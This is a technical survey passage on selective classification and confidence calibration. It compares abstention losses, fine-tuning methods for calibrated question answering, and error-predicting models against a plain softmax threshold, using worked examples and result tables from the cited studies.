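Take two classes, cat and dog, with o = 1.5, and let q be the true probability that a photograph shows a cat. Assume that cat is the likelier class. At this payoff it never helps to bet on dog as well. If the gambler bets b on cat and keeps 1 − b, her expected log wealth is

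q × ln(1 + 0.5b) + (1 − q) × ln(1 − b)

Setting the derivative to zero gives b = 3q − 2. For q = 0.6 this is negative, so she bets nothing. For q = 0.8 she bets 0.4 and holds back 0.6.

| Probability of cat | Bet on cat | Abstention output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.03 |

She starts to bet when q exceeds 1/o, which is 2/3 here. Chow's rule has the same threshold when the penalty for a mistake is twice the reward for a right answer. The loss doesn't determine when the system answers, though. Liu and colleagues use held-out images to choose a cut-off on the abstention output, so one network can be used at any coverage. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) gives a rule with no tuned cut-off, in which the system answers if o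 times the largest class output exceeds the abstention output. In the example, both quantities equal 0.6 at q = 0.8, so the system would answer only when q is above 0.8.

In this ideal case, the abstention output adds nothing to the class probability. When q is above 2/3, it ranks photographs in the same order as q does, and when q is below 2/3, it cannot rank them. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the best abstention score for given class probabilities can be computed without training. They argue that the real benefit of their loss is a better internal representation of the images. As evidence, they plot a network's last hidden layer for handwritten digits, where their loss separates the classes more clearly than ordinary training does. But a better representation improves the classifier itself, so a plain softmax threshold could benefit from it too.

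A gradient step on the loss raises the abstention logit exactly when o × p_y + p_abstain is below 1, meaning the gambler has lost money on that image. Suppose the network assigns 0.1 to the true class, 0.7 to a wrong class and 0.2 to abstention. With o = 1.5, her wealth falls to 0.35 and the abstention logit rises. If the network instead assigns 0.7 to the true class and 0.1 to the wrong one, her wealth grows to 1.25 and the logit falls.

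This causes trouble at the start of training. A new network for ten classes gives each of its 11 outputs about the same value, so every bet loses money on average at any payoff below 10. On CIFAR-10, networks trained with payoffs below 6.3 ended up abstaining on every image. Liu and colleagues avoided this by using ordinary log loss for the first 100 passes through the data, and then found that a payoff of 2.2 worked best. Late in training, a network may fit nearly all its training images and so win nearly every bet, which leaves few examples to teach it to abstain.

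### Self-Adaptive Training

Huang, Zhang and Zhang (2020), in *Self-Adaptive Training*, started from the problem of training data with wrong labels. Their method keeps a target t for each training example, which measures how far to trust its label. The target starts at 1. After an initial period of ordinary training, each pass through the data moves it towards the network's current probability for the label:

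t ← α × t + (1 − α) × p_y

By default α is 0.9. To train abstention, Huang and colleagues add an extra class and use the loss

−t × ln p_y − (1 − t) × ln p_abstain

Suppose a photograph of a dog is labeled "cat", and the network keeps giving cat a probability of 0.2. The target falls to 0.92 after one pass and to 0.48 after ten, which puts more than half of the weight on the abstention class. If the network instead gives the label a probability of 0.99, the target stays near 1 and the loss is almost the same as log loss.

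For a fixed t, the loss is lowest when p_y = t and p_abstain = 1 − t. The running average t then stops changing, whatever its value. The final abstention output therefore depends on how easily the network learned the example. The target stays near 1 for an image that the network fitted early, but if it fitted the image slowly, some of the weight has already shifted to abstention. Self-Adaptive Training can thus retain information about an example's difficulty after the network fits its training data, whereas the gambler's loss does not.

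The running average also makes the network less likely to memorise wrong labels. Huang and colleagues replaced 40% of the CIFAR-10 training labels at random and trained a classifier with their method, without the abstention class. It classified 92.6% of the test images correctly, compared with 81.8% for ordinary training with early stopping.

### The results on CIFAR-10

Huang and colleagues compared the three methods with a plain softmax threshold on CIFAR-10, but copied their rivals' figures from the earlier papers. Feng, Ahmed and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Better Selective Classification*, later trained all four kinds of network themselves. Both comparisons used VGG-16, a standard image classifier. These are the error rates:

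| Method | Full coverage, published | 90% coverage, published | Full coverage, retrained | 90% coverage, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Adaptive Training | 6.05% | 1.93% | 5.91% | 2.18% |
| Deep Gamblers | 6.12% | 2.19% | 6.08% | 2.27% |
| SelectiveNet | 6.79% | 2.43% | 6.47% | 2.49% |
| Plain softmax | 6.79% | 2.89% | 6.61% | 2.63% |

The methods ranked in the same order, but the gap between the best and the worst at 90% coverage shrank from 0.96 to 0.45 points. Copied figures can reflect differences in how each group trained its networks as well as the effect of the method.

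In the full-coverage columns, where no system abstains, the retrained plain classifier made 661 mistakes on the 10,000 test images, and the network with Self-Adaptive Training made 591. Rejecting the plain classifier's 1,000 least confident answers removed about 424 of its mistakes, while the other network's abstention output removed about 395. The network with Self-Adaptive Training ended up with fewer mistakes mainly because it had made fewer to begin with, as the share it caught was only slightly higher, at 67% compared with 64%.

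### Does the trained output select better?

Gangrade, Kag and Saligrama (2020) had already observed, in *Selective Classification via One-Sided Prediction*, that SelectiveNet and Deep Gamblers only marginally outperformed a simple threshold on an ordinary classifier, despite their added complexity.

To test the abstention outputs, Feng and colleagues took a trained network, ignored its selection head or abstention class, and computed a softmax over the original classes alone. They then ranked the inputs by their largest softmax probability. The network and its predictions stay the same, so any change in the error rate at a given coverage comes from the selection score.

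They ran this test on ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes, using ResNet-34 networks and averaging over three training runs:

| Network | Full coverage | 80% coverage, trained output | 80% coverage, softmax | 50% coverage, trained output | 50% coverage, softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelectiveNet | 13.77% | 6.00% | 4.47% | 1.05% | 0.85% |
| Deep Gamblers | 13.49% | 5.21% | 4.52% | 1.55% | 1.31% |
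| Self-Adaptive Training | 13.58% | 5.20% | 4.46% | 1.18% | 0.88% |
| Ordinary classifier | 14.32% | – | 4.99% | – | 1.08% |

The softmax did better than the trained output for all three methods. At 80% coverage, even the ordinary classifier had a lower error rate than the three special networks using their own abstention outputs, although it made the most mistakes at full coverage. When all four networks used the softmax, the special networks' error rates were about half a point lower than the ordinary classifier's. Feng and colleagues conclude that the extra outputs regularise the classifier during training, which makes it generalise better, and that engineers should discard them afterwards.

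The advantage of the softmax varied between datasets. With Self-Adaptive Training at 70% coverage, switching to the softmax cut the error on food photographs from 4.89% to 3.52%. On photographs of car models, the error fell only from 21.3% to 20.7%, less than the variation between training runs. On CIFAR-10 at the same coverage, the abstention output of Deep Gamblers had a lower error than the softmax, 0.30% compared with 0.43%, but the difference is only about nine images out of 7,000. Feng and colleagues regard CIFAR-10 as too easy to separate the methods, which may explain why earlier researchers missed the problem.

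They think the abstention outputs are weak because a separate output has its own parameters, which can fail to generalise even when the classifier does well. They found that SelectiveNet accepted some images its classifier had misclassified with low confidence and rejected others it had classified correctly with high confidence.

In the betting example, a network that minimised the gambler's loss perfectly would put its whole bet on one class whenever q was above 2/3. A softmax over the original classes would then give every such photograph a confidence of 1, and only the abstention output could rank them. On ImageNet-100, the softmax ranked photographs better than the abstention output did, so the trained networks can't have been close to this optimum.

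SelectiveNet also broke down at very low coverage. When Feng and colleagues trained it on ImageNet-100, its error was 49% with a coverage target of 20% and 99% with a target of 10%, the same as random guessing among 100 classes. Selecting examples by softmax instead did not help, because the classifier itself had failed. The researchers suspect that such a low target lets the network give nearly all training examples a weight close to zero. These results come from their own implementation of SelectiveNet, and the original paper did not test coverages below 50%.

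Feng and colleagues then improved the softmax ranking by adding β × H to the loss, where H is the entropy of the output. Pereyra and colleagues had subtracted the same term to discourage confident outputs, so adding it rewards them. With β = 0.01, the term lowered the error of Self-Adaptive Training on ImageNet-100 at 80% coverage from 4.46% to 3.90%, using the softmax as the score. By contrast, methods that make a network less confident can damage its ranking, as label smoothing does. Adding the entropy term could still make calibration worse.

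All of these tests used images from the same population as the training data. A trained abstention output might be more useful for unfamiliar inputs, and Liu and colleagues offer a little evidence for this. They trained a network on two overlapping clusters of points, centred at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and added a third cluster at (5, −5) to the test data. The abstention output rejected the new cluster about as early as it rejected points on the border between the known classes, while an entropy score rejected it only after most of the other points. But (5, −5) lies on the straight line that best separates the training clusters, so a network that learned to abstain along this border could reject the new points without detecting that they were unusual.

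### Training the selection head to follow the softmax

Mishra, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Prior Synchronization via SYNC Loss*, accept that SelectiveNet's selection head is unreliable, but try to repair it. They point out that it learns from the training loss, which is low for nearly every example once the network fits its training data. The head then has little evidence about which inputs are hard. Their method adds a term to SelectiveNet's loss:

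μ × (g − s^γ)²

where s is the largest softmax probability and μ and γ are constants. If the selection head gives an image 0.9 but the largest softmax probability is only 0.5, this term (with γ = 1) pushes g down and the softmax probability up. The two heads therefore influence each other during training.

Mishra and colleagues tested both selection scores on each network, as Feng and colleagues had done. The table gives error rates:

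| Dataset and coverage | SelectiveNet, trained output | SelectiveNet, softmax | SYNC, trained output | SYNC, softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-100, 80% | 11.42% | 11.25% | 10.61% | 11.41% |
| ImageNet-100, 50% | 5.51% | 4.51% | 3.25% | 5.60% |
| CIFAR-100, 80% | 14.41% | 12.25% | 13.06% | 11.73% |
| CIFAR-100, 50% | 10.38% | 4.18% | 3.96% | 3.52% |

On ImageNet-100, the repaired selection head beat the softmax at every coverage from 20% to 90%, so a trained output doesn't always select worse. On CIFAR-100, the softmax remained better at nearly all coverages, and on photographs of car models the two performed almost equally well.

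The ImageNet-100 result needs confirmation. The networks had errors of 20% to 21% at full coverage, compared with about 14% for those of Feng and colleagues. The comparisons at lower coverages also leave out an ordinary classifier with a softmax threshold, which was a strong baseline in the earlier study. At 50% coverage, Deep Gamblers had an error of 18.85% using its own abstention output, while Feng and colleagues had measured 1.55%. A gap this large suggests that the performance of trained abstention outputs depends heavily on the details of training.

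Mishra and colleagues also object that uncalibrated softmax scores make a system accept answers too confidently. But Feng and colleagues choose the threshold on held-out data to reach a given coverage, so only the ranking of the scores matters.

### Abstention in the training of language models

Recent work has applied the idea to language models. Mao, Durand and colleagues (2026), in *SelectLLM*, build selective prediction into fine-tuning and, like SelectiveNet, optimise the model for the questions it will answer. They tested the method on TriviaQA, CommonsenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge) and MedConceptsQA (questions about medical concepts), and report better abstention than standard baselines while accuracy stayed high. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) proposes optimising the trade-off between risk and coverage directly during post-training,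 whereas most existing methods aim at correctness or calibration. Both objectives differ from training a model on examples of "I don't know" replies.

Feng and colleagues' test is equally relevant here. Fine-tuning can lower the error rate at a given coverage by improving either the model's answers or its abstention. To separate the two effects, researchers can keep the fine-tuned model and its answers fixed and compare the trained abstention score with the probability the model assigns to its own answer.

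## Fine-tuning question-answering models for calibrated answers

Most of the image classifiers described so far were trained on only one labelled dataset. Language classifiers after 2018 were usually pretrained on unlabelled text first. BERT and its successor RoBERTa, which was trained for longer on more text, learned to fill in missing words before engineers fine-tuned them on labelled examples of a single task. It was unclear whether these models were as overconfident as the large image classifiers that Guo and colleagues had measured.

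### BERT and RoBERTa on familiar and unfamiliar text

Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, fine-tuned both models on three tasks. In SNLI, the model classifies whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In QQP, it predicts whether two Quora questions mean the same thing, and in SWAG, it picks which of four sentences best continues a description. For each task, they also tested the models on a second dataset not used for training. MNLI covers more kinds of writing than SNLI, TwitterPPDB uses tweets, and HellaSWAG contains continuations selected to be difficult for models of this type.

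These are the results for RoBERTa, with accuracy under ordinary training:

| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling | ECE with label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | SNLI | 91.2% | 0.019 | 0.008 | 0.064 |
| SNLI | MNLI | 78.8% | 0.036 | 0.015 | 0.045 |
| QQP | QQP | 91.1% | 0.023 | 0.009 | 0.061 |
| QQP | TwitterPPDB | 86.7% | 0.096 | 0.079 | 0.089 |
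| SWAG | SWAG | 82.5% | 0.018 | 0.008 | 0.088 |
| SWAG | HellaSWAG | 41.7% | 0.119 | 0.112 | 0.021 |

RoBERTa was well calibrated on familiar data before any correction. On unfamiliar data its ECE rose, but by less than the fall in accuracy might suggest, because RoBERTa also lost much of its confidence. ECE is never smaller than the difference between average confidence and accuracy, so average confidence on HellaSWAG can have been at most about 0.54. ESIM, an older and much smaller network without this kind of pretraining, had an ECE of 0.128 on MNLI and 0.196 on HellaSWAG. On TwitterPPDB, however, ESIM's ECE was 0.084, slightly below the figures for BERT and RoBERTa, so pretraining did not help everywhere.

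Temperature scaling more than halved the expected calibration error (ECE) on familiar data but reduced it little on TwitterPPDB and HellaSWAG. The best temperature for RoBERTa was 1.10 on SWAG and 2.77 on HellaSWAG, so the temperature fitted on SWAG corrected only a small part of the overconfidence on HellaSWAG.

Label smoothing had the opposite profile. It made calibration worse on all three training datasets and much better on HellaSWAG. It lowers confidence everywhere, which helps where a model would otherwise be overconfident and hurts where it was already calibrated. An engineer would have to know in advance how unfamiliar the inputs will be. (Temperature scaling also raised the smoothed models' ECE on familiar data in all six cases. That is odd for a constant fitted on familiar data, since a temperature of 1 would have changed nothing.)

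Later researchers took over the three pairs of datasets as a test bed, among them *Preserving Pre-trained Features Helps Calibrate Fine-tuned Language Models* (2023).

### From token probabilities to a confidence

A text-to-text model such as T5 gives probabilities for single tokens, so its confidence in a whole answer needs a definition. Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020), in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, multiplied the probabilities of the answer's tokens:

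P(Y | X) = P(y₁ | X) × P(y₂ | X, y₁) × …

X is the question, together with any listed options and passage, and y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of answer Y. They then divided by the total for all candidates:

confidence in Y = P(Y | X) / Σ P(Y′ | X), summed over the candidates Y′

One of their questions reads "Oxygen and sugar are the products of", with the options cell division, digestion, photosynthesis and respiration. Suppose a model gives these answers raw probabilities of 0.01, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.06. Dividing each by their sum, 0.10, gives confidences of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, so the model picks respiration. The calculation ignores the other 0.90, which the model assigns to text not on the list.

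Multiple-choice questions come with candidate answers, but Jiang and colleagues had to generate candidates for extractive questions, where the answer is a span of text from a passage. They took the ten most probable first tokens that occur in the passage, scored the spans beginning at each one, and kept the five highest-scoring spans.

### Two losses over the candidates

Jiang and colleagues started with UnifiedQA, a T5 model fine-tuned on many question-answering datasets. Its ordinary training raises the probability of the right answer relative to every other possible text, not just the wrong options. In the example, a model could double the probability of photosynthesis to 0.04 by lowering the probability of text outside the list, and still give respiration a higher probability. They continued the training with losses that compare the right answer directly with the wrong options.

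The softmax-based loss treats the log probability of each candidate, s(Y) = ln P(Y | X), as a logit:

loss = −ln [exp(s(Y)) / Σ exp(s(Y′))]

Y is the right answer, and the sum runs over all candidates, including Y. Since exp(s(Y)) is P(Y | X), the loss is −ln of the confidence in the right answer, or −ln 0.2 = 1.61 in the example. Each question becomes a small classification problem trained on log loss.

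The margin-based loss adds up a penalty for each wrong candidate:

loss = Σ max(0, τ + s(Y′) − s(Y)), summed over the wrong candidates Y′

With τ = 1, respiration contributes 1 + ln(0.06/0.02) = 2.10, and the other two wrong options contribute 0.31 each, for a total of 2.71. The loss reaches zero once the right answer is e^τ times as probable as each wrong one, or 2.7 times for τ = 1. With four options, confidence in the right answer can then be as low as 0.48, whereas log loss would keep pushing it towards 1.

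But the margin-based loss is not a proper scoring rule. Suppose there are two candidates, and the more likely one is correct with probability q, between 0.5 and 1. The expected loss is lowest when the two log probabilities differ by τ, whatever the value of q. For τ = 1, the confidence is then 0.73 whether q is 0.6 or 0.95. A model that minimised this loss perfectly could not rank such questions by confidence. Jiang and colleagues justified the loss empirically, on the grounds that support vector machines, an older kind of classifier, train on a similar loss and give good probabilities after rescaling.

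### Results for UnifiedQA

Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned the version of UnifiedQA with 3 billion parameters on one group of datasets and tested it on others. They used MMLU as a harder multiple-choice test. The table gives the ECE, with accuracy in brackets:

| Training and correction | Multiple choice | MMLU | Extractive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original UnifiedQA | 0.095 (76.9%) | 0.222 (43.7%) | 0.114 (40.1%) |
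| Softmax-based loss | 0.065 (76.7%) | 0.161 (43.3%) | 0.110 (39.4%) |
| Margin-based loss | 0.057 (76.9%) | 0.144 (43.1%) | 0.112 (39.1%) |
| Margin-based loss and temperature scaling | 0.049 (76.9%) | 0.075 (43.1%) | – |
| Margin-based loss and three further steps | 0.044 (74.8%) | 0.079 (43.1%) | – |

The three further steps were temperature scaling, paraphrasing the candidate answers, and adding a retrieved Wikipedia text to the question. Together they gave the lowest ECE on the ordinary multiple-choice tests, but accuracy fell by about two points. The retrieved text seems to have caused the drop, because on its own it lowered accuracy to 74.4%. Temperature scaling alone came within 0.005 of that ECE without lowering accuracy.

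On the photosynthesis question, the original UnifiedQA gave the wrong answer, respiration, a confidence of 1.00. After fine-tuning, the model gave photosynthesis 0.83 and respiration 0.14. This example can't be typical, because fine-tuning corrected the answer here but did not raise average accuracy. It must have made about as many right answers wrong as it corrected.

It is also unclear how much the new losses contributed. On the multiple-choice tests, Jiang and colleagues applied temperature scaling only after the margin-based fine-tuning, and they do not report a figure for the original model with temperature scaling alone. On MMLU, fine-tuning cut the ECE by 0.078, and temperature scaling then cut it by another 0.069. If temperature scaling alone could have achieved most of the total reduction, the fine-tuning was unnecessary.

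On extractive questions, neither loss made much difference, and temperature scaling of the original model only reached 0.107. Jiang and colleagues suspect that automatically built candidate lists are harder to calibrate than lists written by people. One of their examples suggests why. Asked what type of person cannot commit civil disobedience, the model had to divide its confidence among "head of government", "head of government of a country", "public official" and "public officials". These four candidates represent only about two different answers, so each one's share depends partly on the wording.

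Larger models were better calibrated. The original UnifiedQA with 11 billion parameters had an ECE of 0.067 on the multiple-choice tests, and the margin-based loss halved it to 0.034. Guo and colleagues had found the opposite in image classifiers, where calibration got worse with size. Jiang and colleagues think the results differ because language models train on too much text to overfit it the way a ResNet overfits CIFAR-100.

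### A temperature learned on the wrong datasets

The fully corrected model was underconfident on the multiple-choice tests because its temperature, 1.35, came from the training datasets. The best temperature for the test datasets was 1.13, which brought the reliability diagram almost onto the diagonal. If two candidates' log probabilities differ by 3, the likelier one gets a confidence of 0.90 at a temperature of 1.35 and 0.93 at 1.13. The original UnifiedQA had an ECE of 0.133 on the training datasets and 0.095 on the test datasets, so the temperature probably corrected for more overconfidence than the model showed on the test questions.

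The temperature carried over from other data was too low in Desai and Durrett's experiments and too high in Jiang and colleagues', so engineers have no safe rule for whether to raise or lower a temperature before using it on new data.

Fine-tuning can also lose its advantage over temperature scaling on datasets it was not tuned on. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method that fine-tunes chat models on three multiple-choice datasets. On those datasets, it cut the ECE of a Llama 3.1 model from 0.195 to 0.024, compared with 0.113 for temperature scaling. On a fourth dataset, not used for tuning, it cut the ECE from 0.121 to 0.069, no better than the 0.068 from temperature scaling.

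*Towards Objective Fine-tuning* (2025) reports more encouraging results. Its method builds terms such as label smoothing into fine-tuning. When Llama 3 was fine-tuned this way on one science dataset, its calibration also improved on multiple-choice questions about business, history and psychology.

A calibration method designed for multiple choice can make calibration worse when the answers are free text. Jin and colleagues trained models on one set of factual questions, PopQA, and tested them on another, TriviaQA, using a version of ECE for free-form answers. The average error was 0.085 without any calibration and 0.067 with their own method. It was 0.111 with the multiple-choice method, even after they tuned its main setting for each model.

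### Counting every candidate

Jiang and colleagues computed ECE over all candidates, including those the model did not choose. This makes their figures look better than the usual ECE would.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions with four options each. It always gives its chosen answer a confidence of 0.91 and the other three options 0.03 each, and it is right 76 times. Over the chosen answers, the ECE is 0.91 − 0.76 = 0.15. Among the 300 rejected options, 24 are in fact right, a share of 0.08, so the gap there is only 0.05. Averaged over all 400 options, the ECE is

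0.25 × 0.15 + 0.75 × 0.05 = 0.075

which is half the usual figure. With more options the dilution would be greater. An ECE of 0.057 on this scale may therefore stand for a gap of around 0.11 on the answers that a user would see, and nobody should compare it with the figures for RoBERTa or for image classifiers.

More seriously, Jiang and colleagues report accuracy and ECE but not selective risk, AUROC or a risk-coverage curve. Part of their improvement on MMLU came from temperature scaling, which usually changes the ranking of answers very little. The margin-based loss could have improved or worsened that ranking. Their results therefore don't show whether a system using the fine-tuned model would have avoided more mistakes by abstaining.

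### Low ECE with little separation

Si, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Re-Examining Calibration*, showed that a low ECE can mean little for question answering. Their system retrieves ten Wikipedia passages, and a BERT model scores ten stretches of text in each, for 100 candidates in total. They tuned it on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, and also tested it on HotpotQA, where it got only a quarter of the answers right. Temperature scaling cut the ECE on HotpotQA from 0.410 to 0.125 by moving every confidence into the range from 0.1 to 0.5, close to the overall accuracy.

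Si and colleagues proposed a different measure, MacroCE:

MacroCE = ½ × (average of 1 − confidence over right answers + average confidence over wrong answers)

MacroCE is half of 1 minus the difference between a model's average confidence in its right answers and in its wrong ones. A model with constant confidence therefore scores 0.5 whatever its accuracy, and a model that gives 1 to every right answer and 0 to every wrong one scores 0. Temperature scaling barely changed MacroCE on HotpotQA, from 0.457 to 0.455, so average confidence was about 9 percentage points higher for right answers than for wrong ones both before and after scaling.

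This is good evidence that temperature scaling did not make the system better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But MacroCE is a poor target for a calibration method. Its expected value is lowest when the model reports a confidence of 1 for every answer whose chance of being right is above the model's overall accuracy, and 0 for the rest. To minimize it, a model that is right a third of the time would have to report a confidence of 1 for an answer with a 40% chance of being right. A narrow range of confidences also doesn't prevent abstention. If only a quarter of the answers are right, most calibrated confidences should be low, and a system can abstain below a threshold of 0.35 as easily as below one of 0.9.

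### Training BERT to order its confidences

Xin, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *The Art of Abstention*, measured abstention directly and trained for it. They worked with classification tasks and left question answering to future research. Their loss adds a penalty on pairs of examples in a batch:

loss = log loss + λ × Σ max(0, rᵢ − rⱼ)², summed over pairs in which example i has the larger error

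where rᵢ is the confidence on example i. If the model gets one example wrong with a confidence of 0.95 and another right with 0.60, the pair adds 0.35² = 0.12 to the sum. Training then lowers the higher confidence and raises the lower one. Unlike the ranking loss that Moon and colleagues had designed for images, this one asks only for the right order and not for a minimum distance.

In one version, the error is whether the model gets the example wrong at that point in training. This only works while the model still makes mistakes on its training data. BERT trains for just three passes, and Xin and colleagues reported that it still got roughly a fifth of its training examples wrong. The other version averages each example's errors since the start of training, so it still reflects the example's difficulty after the model has learned it.

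The tests covered four models (two sizes of BERT, the smaller but related ALBERT, and an older LSTM network) and three datasets, one of them in two parts. Xin and colleagues report that the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) was about 10% lower than with ordinary training, but this figure uses the better of the two versions in each case, chosen after seeing the results. Averaged over the 16 combinations of model and dataset, the version with current errors lowered AURC by 8.5% and the version with past errors lowered it by 6%, while accuracy hardly changed.

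Xin and colleagues also introduced the reversed pair proportion, the share of all pairs in which a wrong answer has more confidence than a right one. They took it to be independent of accuracy, and concluded from it that stronger models are better at estimating their confidence. But apart from ties it equals

(1 − AUROC) × a × (1 − a)

where a is the accuracy, so it falls as an accurate model becomes more accurate. On MNLI, the larger BERT had the lower proportion, 2.45% compared with 2.55%. After dividing out the accuracies of 86.4% and 84.9%, the AUROC is about 0.79 for the larger model and 0.80 for the smaller one. The larger BERT was more accurate but no better at ranking its answers. Both BERT models did rank far better than the LSTM, whose AUROC on this dataset comes to about 0.70.

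The same calculation supports the new loss. When the penalty included past errors, the larger BERT's confidence scores were better at ranking correct answers above wrong ones. Its AUROC on MNLI rose from 0.79 to about 0.82, although its accuracy fell by almost a point.

Xin and colleagues also tested inputs whose correct label is missing from the candidate set. They removed all "neutral" sentence pairs from the MNLI training data but kept them in the test data, where they made up about a third. The smaller version of BERT could choose only between the other two labels and was right 63.9% of the time. Counting every answer below a confidence threshold as "neutral" raised accuracy to 70.6%, or 71.1% when the model was trained with their loss. These figures are upper limits because they picked the threshold that worked best on the test data. Confidence carried some information about the missing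 label, but not much, and the new loss added little.

### Does anything beat the largest softmax probability?

Varshney, Mishra and Baral (2022), in *Investigating Selective Prediction Approaches Across Several Tasks*, tested whether any known method reliably improves on a plain softmax threshold. They fine-tuned BERT on sentence inference, duplicate detection and question answering, and compared the threshold with Monte Carlo dropout, label smoothing and several separate models that judged BERT's answers. They used 17 datasets. Some came from the same distribution as the training data, some came from other distributions, and some were adversarial, meaning that people designed them to exploit the weaknesses of such models.

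These are some of the AURC figures, multiplied by 100, where lower is better:

| Trained on | Score | Same population | Other datasets | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (questions) | Largest softmax probability | 6.71 | 46.73 | 33.69 |
| SQuAD | Dropout, 30 runs | 6.00 | 44.35 | 33.05 |
| QQP (duplicates) | Largest softmax probability | 2.00 | 31.72 | 60.90 |
| QQP | Dropout, 30 runs | 1.80 | 23.61 | 62.52 |
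| QQP | Label smoothing | 2.08 | 27.92 | 61.92 |
| MNLI (inference) | Largest softmax probability | 5.47 | 16.48 | 28.39 |
| MNLI | Dropout, 30 runs | 4.92 | 16.18 | 29.18 |
| MNLI | Label smoothing | 5.18 | 16.94 | 28.55 |

Varshney and colleagues concluded that no method consistently beat the softmax baseline by a considerable amount in all three settings. Most gains on familiar data were small, and most methods did worse than the baseline on adversarial data.

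Varshney and colleagues' results were slightly better for question answering alone, where dropout beat the softmax in all three settings. However, it needed 30 runs per question, and its margin shrank from 11% on familiar data to 2% on adversarial data. Xin and colleagues had found dropout consistently worse than the softmax, perhaps because they used it differently. They kept the original prediction and used only the variation between runs as a score, whereas Varshney and colleagues combined the runs as an ensemble, which can also make the answers more accurate.

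The study by Varshney and colleagues is often relevant to claims about calibration training, but it tested very little such training. Label smoothing was the only method that changed how BERT learned, and they did not apply it to question answering or test the margin-based loss or the ordering penalty. Label smoothing lowered the AURC on familiar data for four of five training sets but raised it on adversarial data for four of five. On ImageNet, by contrast, Xia and colleagues had found that it harmed abstention on familiar images too.

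The softmax baseline remains competitive on multiple-choice questions. Dakhmouche, Letellier and Gorji (2025), in *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?*, still describe it as the method to beat and cite a large benchmark from the same year. They compared it on MMLU with simple linear models that read a chat model's internal activations. In their results, how well the baseline did depended on the chat model, even among models of similar size. For Llama 3.1 and Ministral, both with about 8 billion parameters, the two approaches had almost the same AUROC, around 0.81 and 0.79. For Qwen3-8B, the softmax reached only 0.65 and the linear models 0.83.

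*MADE* (2026), a benchmark in which models classify reports of medical device problems, found that models fine-tuned for a fixed set of labels were the most reliable for deciding which cases to pass to a human reviewer. Prompted chat models could work if the engineer chose the model carefully. Reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, gave no meaningful estimate of their uncertainty on this task.

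## Training a second model to predict errors

Engineers can also leave the answering model unchanged and train a second, usually much smaller model to predict whether the first model's answer is right. The second model can use information that the softmax probability leaves out, such as the length of a passage, and training it can't make the answers worse.

### From Platt scaling to error prediction

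This approach grew out of Platt scaling, the two-constant correction described earlier. John Platt proposed it in 1999 for support vector machines, which return a score for each input but no probability. The full formula is

P(positive class) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(az + b)))

where z is the score. With few labelled examples to fit a and b, the probabilities can become too extreme, so Platt replaced the targets 1 and 0 with slightly softer ones. If 8 examples are positive, for instance, their target is (8 + 1)/(8 + 2) = 0.9.

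The same formula can predict errors. An engineer collects answers from a finished model, labels each one 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and fits a and b with the model's confidence as z. But as long as a is positive, the formula ranks the answers in the same order as the model's confidence does, so a better ranking requires additional inputs.

In *Confidence Modeling for Neural Semantic Parsing*, Dong, Quirk and Lapata (2018) built an error predictor with many inputs for two semantic parsers, which translated English into code. One generated automation rules, such as turning a phone to full volume at 7 a.m. on weekdays, and the other generated lines of Python. The Python parser was right 54% of the time.

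Some of the inputs came from Monte Carlo dropout. Engineers normally use dropout only during training, to reduce overfitting, but Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani argued in 2016 that leaving it on afterwards gives an estimate of uncertainty. Each run then uses a slightly different network, and large differences between the runs suggest that the training data was not enough to determine the answer. Dong and colleagues ran the parser 30 times per request and measured how much the probability of its output varied.

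They also counted the unknown words in each request, estimated how typical the request was of the training data, and checked whether several outputs had similar probabilities. A set of decision trees combined these measurements into one confidence score. They trained the trees on held-out examples because the parser's results on its own training data would have overstated its accuracy.

This confidence had a rank correlation with output quality of 0.625 for automation rules and 0.793 for Python, compared with 0.477 and 0.694 for the parser's own probability. Leaving out the two measures of unfamiliarity lowered the correlations only to 0.610 and 0.787. But most test requests resembled the training data, so the experiment provides little evidence about how useful these measures are for unfamiliar requests.

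### A test with unfamiliar questions

In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) tested an error predictor on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar questions. They fine-tuned BERT on SQuAD, which has questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. The unfamiliar questions came from five other datasets: NewsQA (news articles), TriviaQA and SearchQA (trivia questions with web pages), HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts) and Natural Questions (real search queries). Every question had an answer in its passage.

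In each experiment, Kamath and colleagues took 2,000 examples for training from one of the five unfamiliar datasets. Half of the 8,000 test questions came from another of the five, which was not used in training, and the other half came from SQuAD. The researchers averaged the results over all 20 such pairs of unfamiliar datasets.

The error predictor was a random forest, which averages the votes of many decision trees. It had seven inputs: BERT's five highest softmax probabilities, the length of the passage and the length of the predicted answer. It was trained on 1,600 SQuAD questions that BERT had not trained on and 1,600 questions from the available unfamiliar dataset. The remaining 400 questions from each set were used to choose its settings.

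| System | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy | AURC × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax probability | 48.2% | 21.1% | 20.5 |
| Softmax probability, BERT also trained on the unfamiliar data | 51.8% | 22.8% | 19.6 |
| Random forest trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% | 19.3 |
| Random forest trained on both | 56.1% | 29.4% | 18.5 |
| Perfect ranking of BERT's answers | 74.9% | 66.6% | 9.6 |

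The last row follows from BERT's accuracy. BERT got 59.9% of the test questions right, so a perfect ranking would accept all of those and then add wrong answers until a fifth of the accepted answers were wrong. Its coverage would be 59.9/0.8 = 74.9%. The forest trained on both kinds of data closed less than a third of the gap between the softmax's coverage and this limit.

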